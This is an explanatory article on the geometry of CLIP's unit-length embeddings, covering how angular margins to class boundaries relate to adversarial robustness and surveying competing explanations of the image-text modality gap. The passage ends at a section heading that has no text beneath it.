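# The geometry of CLIP's normalised embeddings, and whether distance on the hypersphere predicts robustness

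## CLIP's normalised embeddings, distance on the sphere, and adversarial images

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that turns each image or text into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. A photograph and a fitting description of it get similar embeddings. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so they all lie on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one, and the similarity of any two depends only on the angle between them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Many image generators and many language models that accept pictures now build on it.

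It is also easy to make CLIP name the wrong object by changing an image in a way no person would notice. Because the embeddings lie on a sphere, researchers have looked for an explanation in their geometry, but they disagree about what they find. Some blame the modality gap, the separation of image embeddings from text embeddings into different regions of the sphere. Others use angles to recognise attacked images and repair them. A third group thinks the layout of the embeddings matters much less than how strongly the image encoder reacts to small changes in pixels. All three groups use the same few quantities.

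### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its text encoder is a Transformer. For each encoder, a learned linear layer maps the output features into a space that images and texts share, and CLIP then divides the resulting vector by its length. This space has 512 dimensions in the small ViT-B/32 version and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025).

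Normalisation discards each embedding's length. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying each raw embedding by a different positive number would leave every cosine similarity unchanged. CLIP's own classifications therefore don't depend on length. But language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use CLIP's image encoder, take the embeddings before normalisation, so their input includes length as well as position on the sphere.

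During training CLIP receives a batch of N matching pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two unit vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The result is an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Write z_i for the embedding of image i, t_j for the embedding of text j, and τ for a positive number, the temperature. The contrastive loss for image i is then

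loss_i = −log [ exp(z_i·t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·t_j / τ) ].

The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. A corresponding term compares each text with all the images, and CLIP averages the two terms. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false pairs.

This formula depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity in a row of the table rose by 0.1, the image's loss would stay the same. So a photograph only has to lie closer to its own caption than to the other 32,767 captions, and the two can still be far apart.

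The temperature τ determines how much closer the true caption must be than its rivals. The model learns τ from a starting value of 0.07. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100, which keeps τ at or above 0.01, to prevent unstable training. Suppose the true caption's cosine similarity to the image is 0.15 higher than that of every rival in a full batch. Its probability is then about 0.03 per cent at a temperature of 0.07 and 99 per cent at 0.01. A low temperature therefore allows CLIP to satisfy its training objective even if all its image-text similarities fall in a narrow band.

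CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one short text per class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder embeds these texts, and CLIP predicts the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. This is about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, while CLIP used none of them. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings for each class accounted for 3.5 points of CLIP's accuracy.

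They also observe that the procedure amounts to a linear classifier whose inputs and weights have length one and which has no bias term, a constant that could favour a class regardless of the image. Without a bias term, the boundary between two classes has to pass through the centre of the sphere, so it cuts the surface in a great circle, like the equator (or the higher-dimensional equivalent). This makes distances to the boundary easy to compute.

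### Cosine, chord and arc

Let c be the cosine similarity of two embeddings z and t. Multiplying out the square gives the straight-line distance between them:

‖z − t‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖t‖² − 2 z·t = 2 − 2c, so ‖z − t‖ = √(2 − 2c).

The Euclidean distance between two normalised embeddings is the length of the chord joining them through the inside of the sphere. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path along the surface. On a sphere of radius one, it equals the angle between the two vectors in radians, arccos c, where c is their cosine similarity.

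| Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance (radians) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.8 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 36.9° |
| 0.28 | 1.200 | 1.287 | 73.7° |
| 0.25 | 1.225 | 1.318 | 75.5° |
| 0 | 1.414 | 1.571 | 90° |
| −1 | 2 | 3.142 | 180° |

Both distances fall as c rises from −1 to 1, so the text with the highest cosine similarity to an image also has the shortest chord and the shortest arc. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, rely on this when they define nearest neighbours by straight-line distance and note that cosine similarity gives the same answer. Geodesic distance does too, so a classifier that picks the geodesically nearest class text makes the same predictions as CLIP's ordinary classifier, including the same mistakes. If someone reports that switching to geodesic distance improved accuracy, something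 besides the distance measure must have changed.

Averaging is one case where the choice between straight-line and arc distance could matter. Take three points on a circle, two at 0° and one at 90°. Adding the vectors and rescaling the sum to length one gives a point at 26.6°, while the point with the smallest sum of squared arc lengths to the three is at 30°. When the 80 phrasings of a class name are averaged, such a difference would move the class embedding and could change predictions. The effect is probably small there, since phrasings of one name ought to lie close together. *MARGIN* (2026), which deals with a different classification problem, proves a bound of this type for the angle between the normalised mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the others). That angle shrinks to zero as the cluster tightens.

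Interpolating along a straight line and rescaling also differs from moving along the sphere's surface. For an image embedding and a text embedding 73.7° apart, a mixture of three parts image and one part text has a length of 0.85. Rescaling it to length one puts it 16.3° along the arc from the image, whereas a quarter of the arc is 18.4°. Both methods follow the same great circle and agree at the endpoints and the halfway point, but elsewhere the same mixing fraction gives different positions. *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms* (Tabaghi, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for exact movement along the surface: rotating a point z by an angle φ in a direction u (a unit vector perpendicular to z) leads to z cos φ + u sin φ.

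Geodesic distance and cosine similarity also differ in their gradients, the slopes that training follows. As two embeddings move apart along the sphere, their geodesic distance grows at a constant rate, while their cosine similarity changes at a rate equal to the sine of the angle between them, which is only 0.047 at 2.7°. A loss based on cosine similarity therefore gives a strong gradient for embeddings that have drifted far and a very weak one for those that have drifted a little, whereas an arccos loss gives an equally strong gradient for both.

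In *TASSO*, Sun, Barbato and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder on a sequence of new tasks. To keep it from forgetting, they used an arccos loss that penalised the geodesic distance between each image's new embedding and its previous one. They argue that straight-line distance doesn't match the shape of the embedding space because it cuts through the sphere. That can't be the whole explanation, because chord and arc distance rank all pairs identically, so any advantage of the arc must come through the gradients. After training, Sun and colleagues still predict by highest cosine similarity. Outside CLIP, *GeoDM* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a spherical distance in training, as part of the objective for condensing a large dataset into a small synthetic one.

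### How far an image is from a mistake

Three distances are easy to confuse when discussing robustness: the distance from an image embedding to the text embedding of its own class, the distance from the image embedding to the decision boundary, beyond which the model would predict another class, and the distance between the clean embedding and the embedding after an attack. These can differ by a factor of twenty or more for the same image.

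An image of class y might have a similarity of 0.28 to its own class text t_y and 0.25 to the text t_j of a rival class, with a similarity of 0.8 between the two texts. The angle between the image and its class text is then arccos 0.28, about 74°. Although this angle is large, CLIP classifies the image correctly because it picks the text with the highest similarity, and the rival text is at 75.5°.

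The margin is an image's similarity to the correct class text minus its highest similarity to any wrong class text. If the wrong class text in this example is the one most similar to the image, the margin is 0.03. A negative margin means CLIP has misclassified the image.

To turn the difference in similarity into an angle, start from the boundary. It consists of all unit vectors that are equally similar to both texts, in other words those whose dot product with t_y − t_j is zero. These vectors form a slice through the centre of the sphere, and t_y − t_j points straight out of that slice. Dividing t_y − t_j by its length gives a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The dot product of the image with this unit vector is the image's height above the slice, and on a unit sphere the height is the sine of the angle. Hence

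angle to the boundary between y and j = arcsin( z·(t_y − t_j) / ‖t_y − t_j‖ ).

Tabaghi and colleagues prove that this arcsine is the shortest distance along the sphere. In the example, the numerator is 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the two texts, √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.632. The quotient is 0.0474, and its arcsine is 2.7°.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity as a cosine. If ρ is the similarity of the two texts, the image's highest cosine similarity to any point on the boundary is √(1 − 0.03² / (2(1 − ρ))). Here that is 0.9989, which is again 2.7°.

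So the image is 74° from its class text but only 2.7° from being misclassified. This is possible because most of its embedding lies in directions unrelated to the difference between the two texts, and those directions contribute equally to both similarities. Rotating the embedding to the boundary by the shortest route makes its similarity to both texts 0.265 and increases its angle to its own class text by less than one degree.

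The probabilities don't give much warning either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, define them in the usual way, by dividing each similarity by the temperature, taking the exponential and normalising. At a temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.03 becomes 3, and e³ is about 20. The odds in favour of the correct class are therefore about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent if there are only two classes. At a temperature of 0.07, the odds would be about 3 to 2, although the geometry, including the 2.7° angle, would be the same.

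With more than two classes, the angle to the decision boundary is the smallest of the angles to the boundaries with each rival class, and the runner-up does not always give the smallest. Suppose the example had a third class, with a similarity of 0.24 to the image and 0.3 to the correct class text. This class is less similar to the image than the runner-up is, but its text is so different from the correct one that a small rotation closes the gap. Dividing the margin of 0.04 by √1.4 gives an angle of 1.9°. Two images with equal margins can therefore be at different angles from a mistake, depending on how similar the class texts are.

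Liu and colleagues prove a simpler guarantee that uses only the margin. If the margin is g, moving the embedding a straight-line distance of less than g/2 cannot change the prediction. For a margin of 0.03, that distance is 0.015, or about 0.9°. The true limit in the two-class example is three times as large. The guarantee is lower because it allows for the worst case, where the two class texts are on opposite sides of the sphere, while the texts here are only 37° apart.

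The distance between a clean embedding and its attacked version is another quantity, which depends on how the encoder maps the changed image. If the attack rotates the embedding by less than its angle to the boundary (the margin), the prediction doesn't change. A larger rotation may also leave the prediction unchanged, because an embedding can move far parallel to the boundary without crossing it. Liu and colleagues measure the margin and the clean-to-attacked distance in separate analyses.

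Xia and colleagues count an image's features as protected if the attacked embedding keeps a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the clean one. That allows a rotation of up to 60°, which may be acceptable for some uses, but an image 2.7° from the boundary could change class after a much smaller rotation. For predictions, they therefore use the class texts to compute a separate threshold, which would be 0.9989 for this image.

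### Adversarial images and other kinds of robustness

An adversarial image is one altered by a small perturbation chosen to make the model err. Schlarmann and colleagues define it for CLIP by three conditions: the class text most similar to the altered image is not the correct one, the change stays within a fixed size, and the result is still a valid image. The maximum size allowed is called the perturbation budget. Researchers usually limit the change to each pixel value separately. Digital images store each pixel's red, green and blue values in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most four steps. Projected gradient descent, the usual test method, repeatedly adjusts the image in a direction that increases the model's error and brings it back within the budget after each adjustment.

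Experiments report clean accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly before an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly afterwards. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) give results for unprotected CLIP ViT-B/32 on nine datasets, with a budget of 1/255, which lets the attack change each pixel value by at most one step. Accuracy falls from 87.4 to 1.0 per cent on pictures of pets, from 83.9 to 0.7 on food and from 52.0 to 0.0 on cars. Robust accuracy is highest on Caltech101, a dataset of general objects, at 14.7 per cent, compared with a clean accuracy of 85.7.

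And yet CLIP became known partly for its robustness. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven datasets that show familiar ImageNet classes in unfamiliar ways, for example as sketches or from unusual viewpoints. Ordinary ImageNet models do much worse on these than on ImageNet itself; a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes. Zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75 per cent of that gap in accuracy. This is robustness to natural changes in the data, where nobody has computed a perturbation against the model. Radford and colleagues explicitly separate such changes from adversarial attacks and other artificial alterations, partly because earlier work had found that techniques which help with artificial alterations often fail to help with natural ones. (One of the seven datasets has the name ImageNet Adversarial, confusingly. It contains newly collected pictures, not perturbed ones.)

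Chowers and colleagues use robustness in a different sense, to mean how rarely the model's output changes when the embeddings move slightly. Embedding noise moves them at random, and can stand in for the rounding errors that arise when a database stores embeddings with fewer digits. Rewording a class text also moves an embedding, though not at random, and they report that changing the caption template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6 per cent.

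An attack moves an embedding towards a mistake much more efficiently than random noise does, because the attacker chooses the direction. The example image needs a shift of 0.047 straight towards the boundary. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to that one, so a random shift of the same length typically moves the embedding only about one twenty-third of the way to the boundary, or as far away from it.

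An attacker also works on pixels, and the angles don't show how many degrees a perturbation of at most 4/255 can move an embedding. That depends on the encoder. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out that unless something limits how far the encoder can stretch distances between inputs, an arbitrarily small change to the image can produce an arbitrarily large change in the embedding space.

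## Where image and text embeddings lie, and why the two groups stay apart

Trained CLIP models place images in one region of the unit hypersphere and texts in another. If contrastive training succeeded completely, one might expect each image to share a point with its caption, and different pairs to spread over the whole surface. Researchers still disagree about why the two groups stay apart.

### The ideal: matching pairs coincide and points spread evenly

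Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave this ideal a precise form. They studied contrastive learning with a single encoder f, where a matching pair consists of two altered versions of one picture, such as two crops. Their alignment loss is the average distance between the embeddings of a matching pair (x, y), raised to a positive power α:

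alignment loss = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α,

where E stands for the average. It is zero when matching pairs coincide. With α = 2, it equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity of matching pairs.

Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere. Here x and y are two inputs picked independently, and t is a positive constant:

uniformity loss = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²).

Pairs that lie close together contribute most to this average, so the loss falls as the points spread out. Wang and Isola prove that only an even distribution over the sphere minimises it. Average cosine similarity would be a worse measure because it is lowest whenever the embeddings average to zero, even if half sit at one pole and half at the other. For t = 2, the uniformity loss is 0 if all embeddings coincide and about −4 if they cover a 512-dimensional sphere evenly.

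The link to the contrastive loss is a limit theorem. As the number M of non-matching examples grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x log E_x′ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ),

where x′ is an independent input. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity, where an encoder can achieve it, minimises the second. No encoder can have both on a finite dataset. If all versions of a picture share one embedding, a thousand pictures occupy at most a thousand points, and these can't cover a sphere.

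CLIP has two encoders that share no weights, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) describe the difference in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. With one encoder, pushing non-matching examples apart spreads a single population over the sphere. CLIP's loss only compares images with texts, so moving every image away from every text also makes non-matching pairs less similar. If such a move lowers all similarities equally, the loss stays the same.

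### Two cones and the distance between them

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were the first to describe the modality gap in general terms. They found it in CLIP and in models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences. They embedded 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO, a standard dataset of captioned photographs, and compared every pair of embeddings from the same encoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, and even the lowest similarities were positive (0.05 and 0.01). If the embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, the average would be zero. Liang and colleagues call this concentration the cone effect.

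If pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of 0.47, the mean of all the image embeddings has a length of √0.47, or 0.69, and a typical image lies about 47° from it. For texts the angle is about 44°. Cones this wide still cover a vanishingly small fraction of the sphere, because in 512 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to 90° from any chosen direction.

Liang and colleagues define the gap vector as the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. In CLIP its length is 0.82. Its squared length equals the average similarity between two images, plus that between two texts, minus twice that between an image and a text. The figures above therefore give an average similarity of about 0.15 between an image and a text chosen at random, compared with about 0.5 between two embeddings of the same kind.

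The gap also limits how similar matching pairs can be. Their average squared distance is at least the squared length of the gap vector, so their average cosine similarity is at most 1 − 0.82²/2, or 0.66. Real pairs are further apart than this minimum distance. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on MS-COCO, the gap was 0.88 and the alignment measure was 1.38. If every matching pair had differed by the same shift, the alignment measure would have been no more than 0.88.

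Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, compared the mean of each coordinate for images and texts. Most means were nearly equal, but a few differed enormously, and two coordinates were enough to separate the groups perfectly. Setting the most different coordinates to zero and rescaling the vectors closed the gap between the groups, but accuracy dropped sharply and recovered only partly as they zeroed more coordinates.

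### Is the gap the same for every pair?

Chowers and colleagues distinguish the global gap, between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, from the local gap, between one image and its own caption. They also assume global orthogonality, meaning that the gap vector is perpendicular to the differences among images and to the differences among texts. If the gap vector is taken to point from south to north, all images then lie on one parallel of latitude and all texts on another. If the equator split the gap of 0.82 equally, the parallels would be at 24° north and 24° south. Images would differ from one another only in longitude, and so would texts, but a sphere in 512 dimensions has many directions of longitude.

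To test the assumption, Chowers and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gap vector and each embedding's deviation from its group mean. It was close to zero for several models and datasets, which agrees with earlier measurements by Zhang and colleagues (2023). This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because an arbitrary direction in 512 dimensions would also give values near zero. A better test would be whether embeddings vary less along the gap than along other directions. Schrodi and colleagues found that the coordinates which drive the gap vary a lot within one group and hardly at all within the other, which doesn't fit well with embeddings varying less along the gap. Chowers and colleagues also say that the gap vector is not completely orthogonal in practice, and they correct for this before using it.

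*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the distance between an image or video and its caption has almost no variance on MS-COCO and on MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, and concludes that the gap is nearly the same for all pairs. But two captions can be equally far from their images while lying in different directions from them.

Comparing the nearest neighbours of each class suggests that the directions differ. If the images were a shifted copy of the texts, the classes nearest to "dog" among the image embeddings would also be the nearest among the text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each class and measured how far the two rankings of neighbours disagreed, on a scale where identical rankings score 0 and unrelated rankings score about 0.5. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 0.5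 on CIFAR-100 and on three sets of 100 ImageNet classes. A constant, perpendicular gap is therefore a useful approximation to the difference between the group means, but a poor description of how individual images relate to their captions.

### Before normalisation: two shells that miss the centre

Normalisation puts every embedding at distance one from the origin, which hides part of the structure. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, therefore studied the vectors that the ViT-B/32 encoders produce before normalisation. They subtracted the mean image vector from the vector of each MS-COCO image. The lengths of the resulting vectors averaged 7.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so the image vectors form a thin shell around their mean. The text vectors form a similar shell around their own mean. Thin shells are normal in high dimensions, because the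 squared length is a sum over hundreds of coordinates whose random differences largely cancel.

Each shell is an ellipsoid because some coordinates vary far more than others, and it is tilted because coordinates are correlated. The distance from the origin to the shell's centre is 0.94 times the shell's radius for images and 1.03 times for texts.

These two ratios account for the cones, which appear because each shell of embeddings is centred away from the origin. Each raw image embedding is the mean m plus a deviation of length s. In high dimensions, two deviations are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to m, so the dot product of two embeddings is about ‖m‖², and the squared length of each is about ‖m‖² + s². Their cosine similarity is therefore about r²/(1 + r²), where r = ‖m‖/s. Ratios of 0.94 and 1.03 give similarities of 0.47 and 0.51, the same averages that Liang and colleagues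 measured.

Levi and Gilboa argue that this arrangement helps CLIP deal with uncertainty. A batch may contain several pictures of people in a street, and a caption written for one could fit the others equally well, but the loss treats those pairs as non-matching. These false negatives increase the loss less if the model is less confident about common scenes. An embedding near the mean direction of an off-centre shell has a fairly high similarity to everything, which lowers the model's confidence, while an embedding further from the mean is less similar to the others. In a simulation with 1,000 random vectors, moving the centre of the shell away from the origin created this difference between central and outlying vectors, which was almost absent when the centre was at the origin.

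From this they predict that common content lies close to the mean and rare content farther away. They measure how common an item is by its conformity, its average cosine similarity to all other items of its kind. Low-conformity images in MS-COCO show distinctive people or objects, and low-conformity captions are more exotic. Conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with similarity to the mean, but this follows almost automatically, since the average of many dot products is the dot product with the average. The examples fit the prediction, but a direct test would need counts of how often content occurred in CLIP's training data, which conformity doesn't measure.

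Levi and Gilboa use the same idea to explain the gap. An ordinary picture can have an unusual caption, or the reverse. If the two shared a point, it would have to be near the mean for one and far from it for the other. Separate regions let each encoder place its item according to that item's uncertainty. To support this, they shifted the centre of the image shell to a range of positions, from the origin to twice its actual distance. The conformity distributions of images and texts matched best near CLIP's actual position, and the contrastive loss was close to its lowest there too. Moving the shell to the origin reduced the loss for correctly matched pairs but raised it for the rest. The trained position is thus a good compromise for this loss, as one would expect after training on it, but the result doesn't explain how the encoders reached that position.

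### What whitening shows about raw angles

If two unrelated photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.47, the angle between them is 62° instead of 90°, and much of that closeness is due to the offset they share. A few coordinates with large variance distort angles further. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, remove both effects by whitening the embeddings. For each modality separately, they compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together. Each raw embedding z then becomes

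w = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ), and u = w / ‖w‖.

After the first step the data vary equally in all directions, and the second puts them back on a unit hypersphere.

Whitening changes the angles between embeddings. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and two images deviate from the mean by (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 8/10, an angle of 37°. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at 90°. The raw angle was small because both images lie on the same side of the mean along the first coordinate, which varies most. Yu and colleagues show that the whitened cosine is always a Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions of the original space along which the data vary less. They argue that if one normalises first and skips the whitening, clusters tend to follow the high-variance directions instead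 of meanings.

They then fit 500 clusters to the whitened points. Each cluster has a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a bell curve that is equally wide in all directions. Its density at u is proportional to exp(κ m·u), where the unit vector m is the cluster's centre and κ determines how tightly the points gather around m. The mixture's density is a weighted sum of the 500 cluster densities. Expectation-maximisation alternates between assigning each embedding to clusters in proportion to how well they fit it and recomputing the weights, centres and values of κ. Many clusters correspond to recognisable themes, such as street scenes, laptops on tables or bowls of fruit.

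Yu and colleagues compare the mixture with a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around one mean, fitted to whitened embeddings. The Gaussian treats rare captions as abnormal. Its scores separate frequent from rare concepts with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 would mean no systematic difference. The mixture lowers this to 0.58. It also detects images from a different dataset better. With thresholds that accept 95 per cent of MS-COCO images, the mixture wrongly accepts 48 per cent of the foreign ones, compared with 68 per cent for the Gaussian. Some of the improvement may come from overfitting, since the density is fitted and evaluated on the same MS-COCO validation set, and 500 clusters for about 5,000 images leaves an average of about ten images per cluster.

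The mixture describes the structure within each group but can't explain the gap between them, because subtracting separate means from the images and texts removes that gap first. CLIP also classifies using raw angles, not whitened ones. A raw angle combines a difference in content with a shared offset and the effect of a few dominant directions, so for robustness, ten degrees in one direction need not mean the same as ten degrees in another.

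### Initialisation and temperature

Researchers have blamed the gap mainly on the encoders' random starting weights, the low temperature in the loss, embeddings that occupy too few dimensions, and captions that contain less information than images. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists most of these proposals and notes that most of the supporting work relied on numerical examples with few pairs. Several of these causes may well act together.

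The case that initialisation causes the gap starts from the cone effect, in which an encoder's embeddings occupy a narrow cone. Liang and colleagues found that pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in an untrained ResNet, and that a cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise. The effect is largely due to nonlinear activation functions, which keep a network's layers from reducing to a single matrix multiplication. In their simulations, networks without these functions showed little of the effect, while two layers with a sigmoid activation were enough to reach an average similarity of 0.99. When they initialised the same architecture 25 times and gave every copy the same data, each copy produced a different cone. CLIP's two encoders therefore start with cones in different places, so the gap exists before training.

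*Mind the Gap* (2022) tested how much initialisation affects the final gap between image and text embeddings by training CLIP from scratch on MS-COCO at a temperature of 0.01. With ordinary initialisation, the gap went from 1.19 to 1.30. When the text embeddings were first rotated to nearly coincide with the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Starting weights affect the final size of the gap, but training can create one where there was almost none. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) comes to a similar conclusion from a simulation that removed the starting gap and other suspected causes but still had a gap after training. It proposes replacing the name "modality gap" with "contrastive gap".

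Mager and colleagues removed the difference between modalities altogether. They gave two small vision transformers identical starting weights, then trained them, without sharing weights, on two randomly altered versions of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the mean embeddings of the two encoders ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could tell with 100 per cent accuracy which encoder an embedding came from. The distance shrank steadily as they raised the temperature, reaching 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. It stayed about there at higher temperatures, and the classifier did no better than guessing. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, so it trains in the range where the gap appears.

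Liang and colleagues observed the influence of temperature in two experiments. In the first, they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the gap vector. This raised the loss at a temperature of 0.01, where the loss was lowest at CLIP's actual gap of 0.82, but lowered it at higher temperatures. In the second, they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures between 0.01 and 1, and the final gap was smaller at each higher temperature.

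Mager and colleagues argue that a low temperature keeps images and texts apart partly because the model makes mistakes it can't eliminate. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.6 to a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.01, with only these two captions, the loss is 10. If the model compresses all similarities towards their mean until the difference is 0.01, the ranking is still wrong but the loss is only 1.3. At low temperatures, such errors add so much to the loss that the model does better with a narrow range of similarities. A narrow range alone doesn't explain the gap, because similarities would also be nearly equal if all images and texts collapsed onto one point. Mager and colleagues add that the loss pulls matching pairs towards a similarity of 1 and non-matching ones towards 0. The compromise between these pulls and the narrow range is a tight cluster of texts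 at some distance from the image.

A simulation by Liang and colleagues fits this account. They placed six image-text pairs on an ordinary three-dimensional sphere and mismatched two of them so that each image was closer to the other's text than to its own. At a low temperature, closing the gap raised the loss, but this effect disappeared when they removed the mismatch. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents a Vietnamese image-text model, summarises a mathematical analysis of training in which mismatched pairs and the learnable temperature are also key contributors to the gap.

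If the gap comes from a loss that only compares images with texts, adding other comparisons should shrink it. Mager and colleagues tested this by swapping the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch, so that the loss also compared images with images and texts with texts. Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs reduced the gap of the fine-tuned CLIP from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9 to 54.0 per cent. Swapping half of the pairs reduced the gap to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent. Raising the temperature to 0.70 also closed the gap almost completely, but accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent. A low temperature evidently helps the model tell similar classes apart, and the gap is a side effect that a different loss can mostly avoid.

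### Two theorems about how training treats the gap

Chowers and colleagues explain step by step why a gap that exists at the start can survive. They treat the embeddings as points that gradient descent can move freely. Take the text t_i, whose matching image is z_i. Let P(k,i) be the probability that image k assigns to text i among all texts, and R(k,i) the probability that text i assigns to image k among all images. Up to a positive factor, a training step moves t_i in the direction

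(z_i − t_i) − Σ_k ½ [P(k,i) + R(k,i)] (z_k − t_i).

The first part pulls the text towards its own image, and the sum pushes it away from all images, including its own.

The probabilities that one text assigns to all images add up to 1, as do those that one image assigns to all texts. But the total probability that text i receives from all images, S_i = Σ_k P(k,i), can be more or less than 1. The weights in the sum therefore add up to (1 + S_i)/2. The push away from the images is stronger than the pull towards them when S_i is above 1, and weaker when S_i is below 1.

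Theorem 3.1 describes the beginning of training. It assumes that images and texts form two tight clusters, with a distance between them much larger than the spread within each. Chowers and colleagues confirmed this starting condition for 50 random initialisations of CLIP ViT-B/32. A text slightly closer to the images than other texts are is more similar to every image, so it receives more than its share of probability and training pushes it back. A text slightly farther away receives less, and training pulls it closer. With a gap of 1.19 and CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, a text that is closer by 0.01 receives about 17 per cent more than its share. Both kinds of text move towards the middle of their cluster, as do the images, so the variance along the gap shrinks.

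In the proof, the neglected terms and the shrinking effect are both of the same order as the spread of the clusters. The shrinking effect dominates because it is divided by the temperature. Although the theorem's statement doesn't mention it, the argument is therefore strongest when the temperature is low, provided the clusters are tight enough for the approximation to hold.

Theorem 3.2 applies once the variance along some direction has vanished, so that all images have the same coordinate a in that direction and all texts have the same coordinate b. The theorem also assumes that the two matrices of probabilities are doubly stochastic from then on, meaning that each row and each column adds up to 1. Every S_i is therefore exactly 1. Along the direction without variance, the pull and the push on each text both equal a − b, so they cancel and the gap does not change. In all other directions,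 training can continue to bring matching pairs together. At the end, every image differs from its text by the same vector, which is perpendicular to the variation within both groups.

The matrices are doubly stochastic in a perfect matching, for example, where nearly all of each image's probability goes to its own text and nearly all of each text's probability goes to its own image. The loss is then close to zero and almost no gradient is left to close the gap, even though the lowest possible loss would require the pairs to coincide. In simulations with 500 pairs in 64 dimensions, the values of S_i were uneven at first and approached 1 during training.

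The theorems depend on these conditions. When Chowers and colleagues set the temperature to 1 or slightly higher, the gap closed during training despite a large starting distance. Their formula uses squared distances, so a temperature of 1 corresponds to 0.5 in CLIP's formula. They attribute such cases to matrices that were not doubly stochastic throughout training.

Simulations and experiments differ on whether a gap can develop when there is none at the start. In the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, a gap of zero stayed at zero at all temperatures. In experiments with real encoders by Liang and colleagues and by Mager and colleagues, a gap of about 0.75 developed from almost nothing. A likely reason for the difference is that the simulated points move freely and can reach a perfect matching, while an encoder has to give similar inputs similar embeddings and will keep confusing some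 of them. The two theorems explain well how a gap persists and why it might end up perpendicular to the variation within each group, but the account based on unavoidable errors fits the experiments better as an explanation of how a gap can arise from nothing. Chowers and colleagues still rely on the gap being perpendicular when they argue that closing it would make CLIP's predictions more stable under embedding noise.

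### Too few dimensions, or captions that leave too much out

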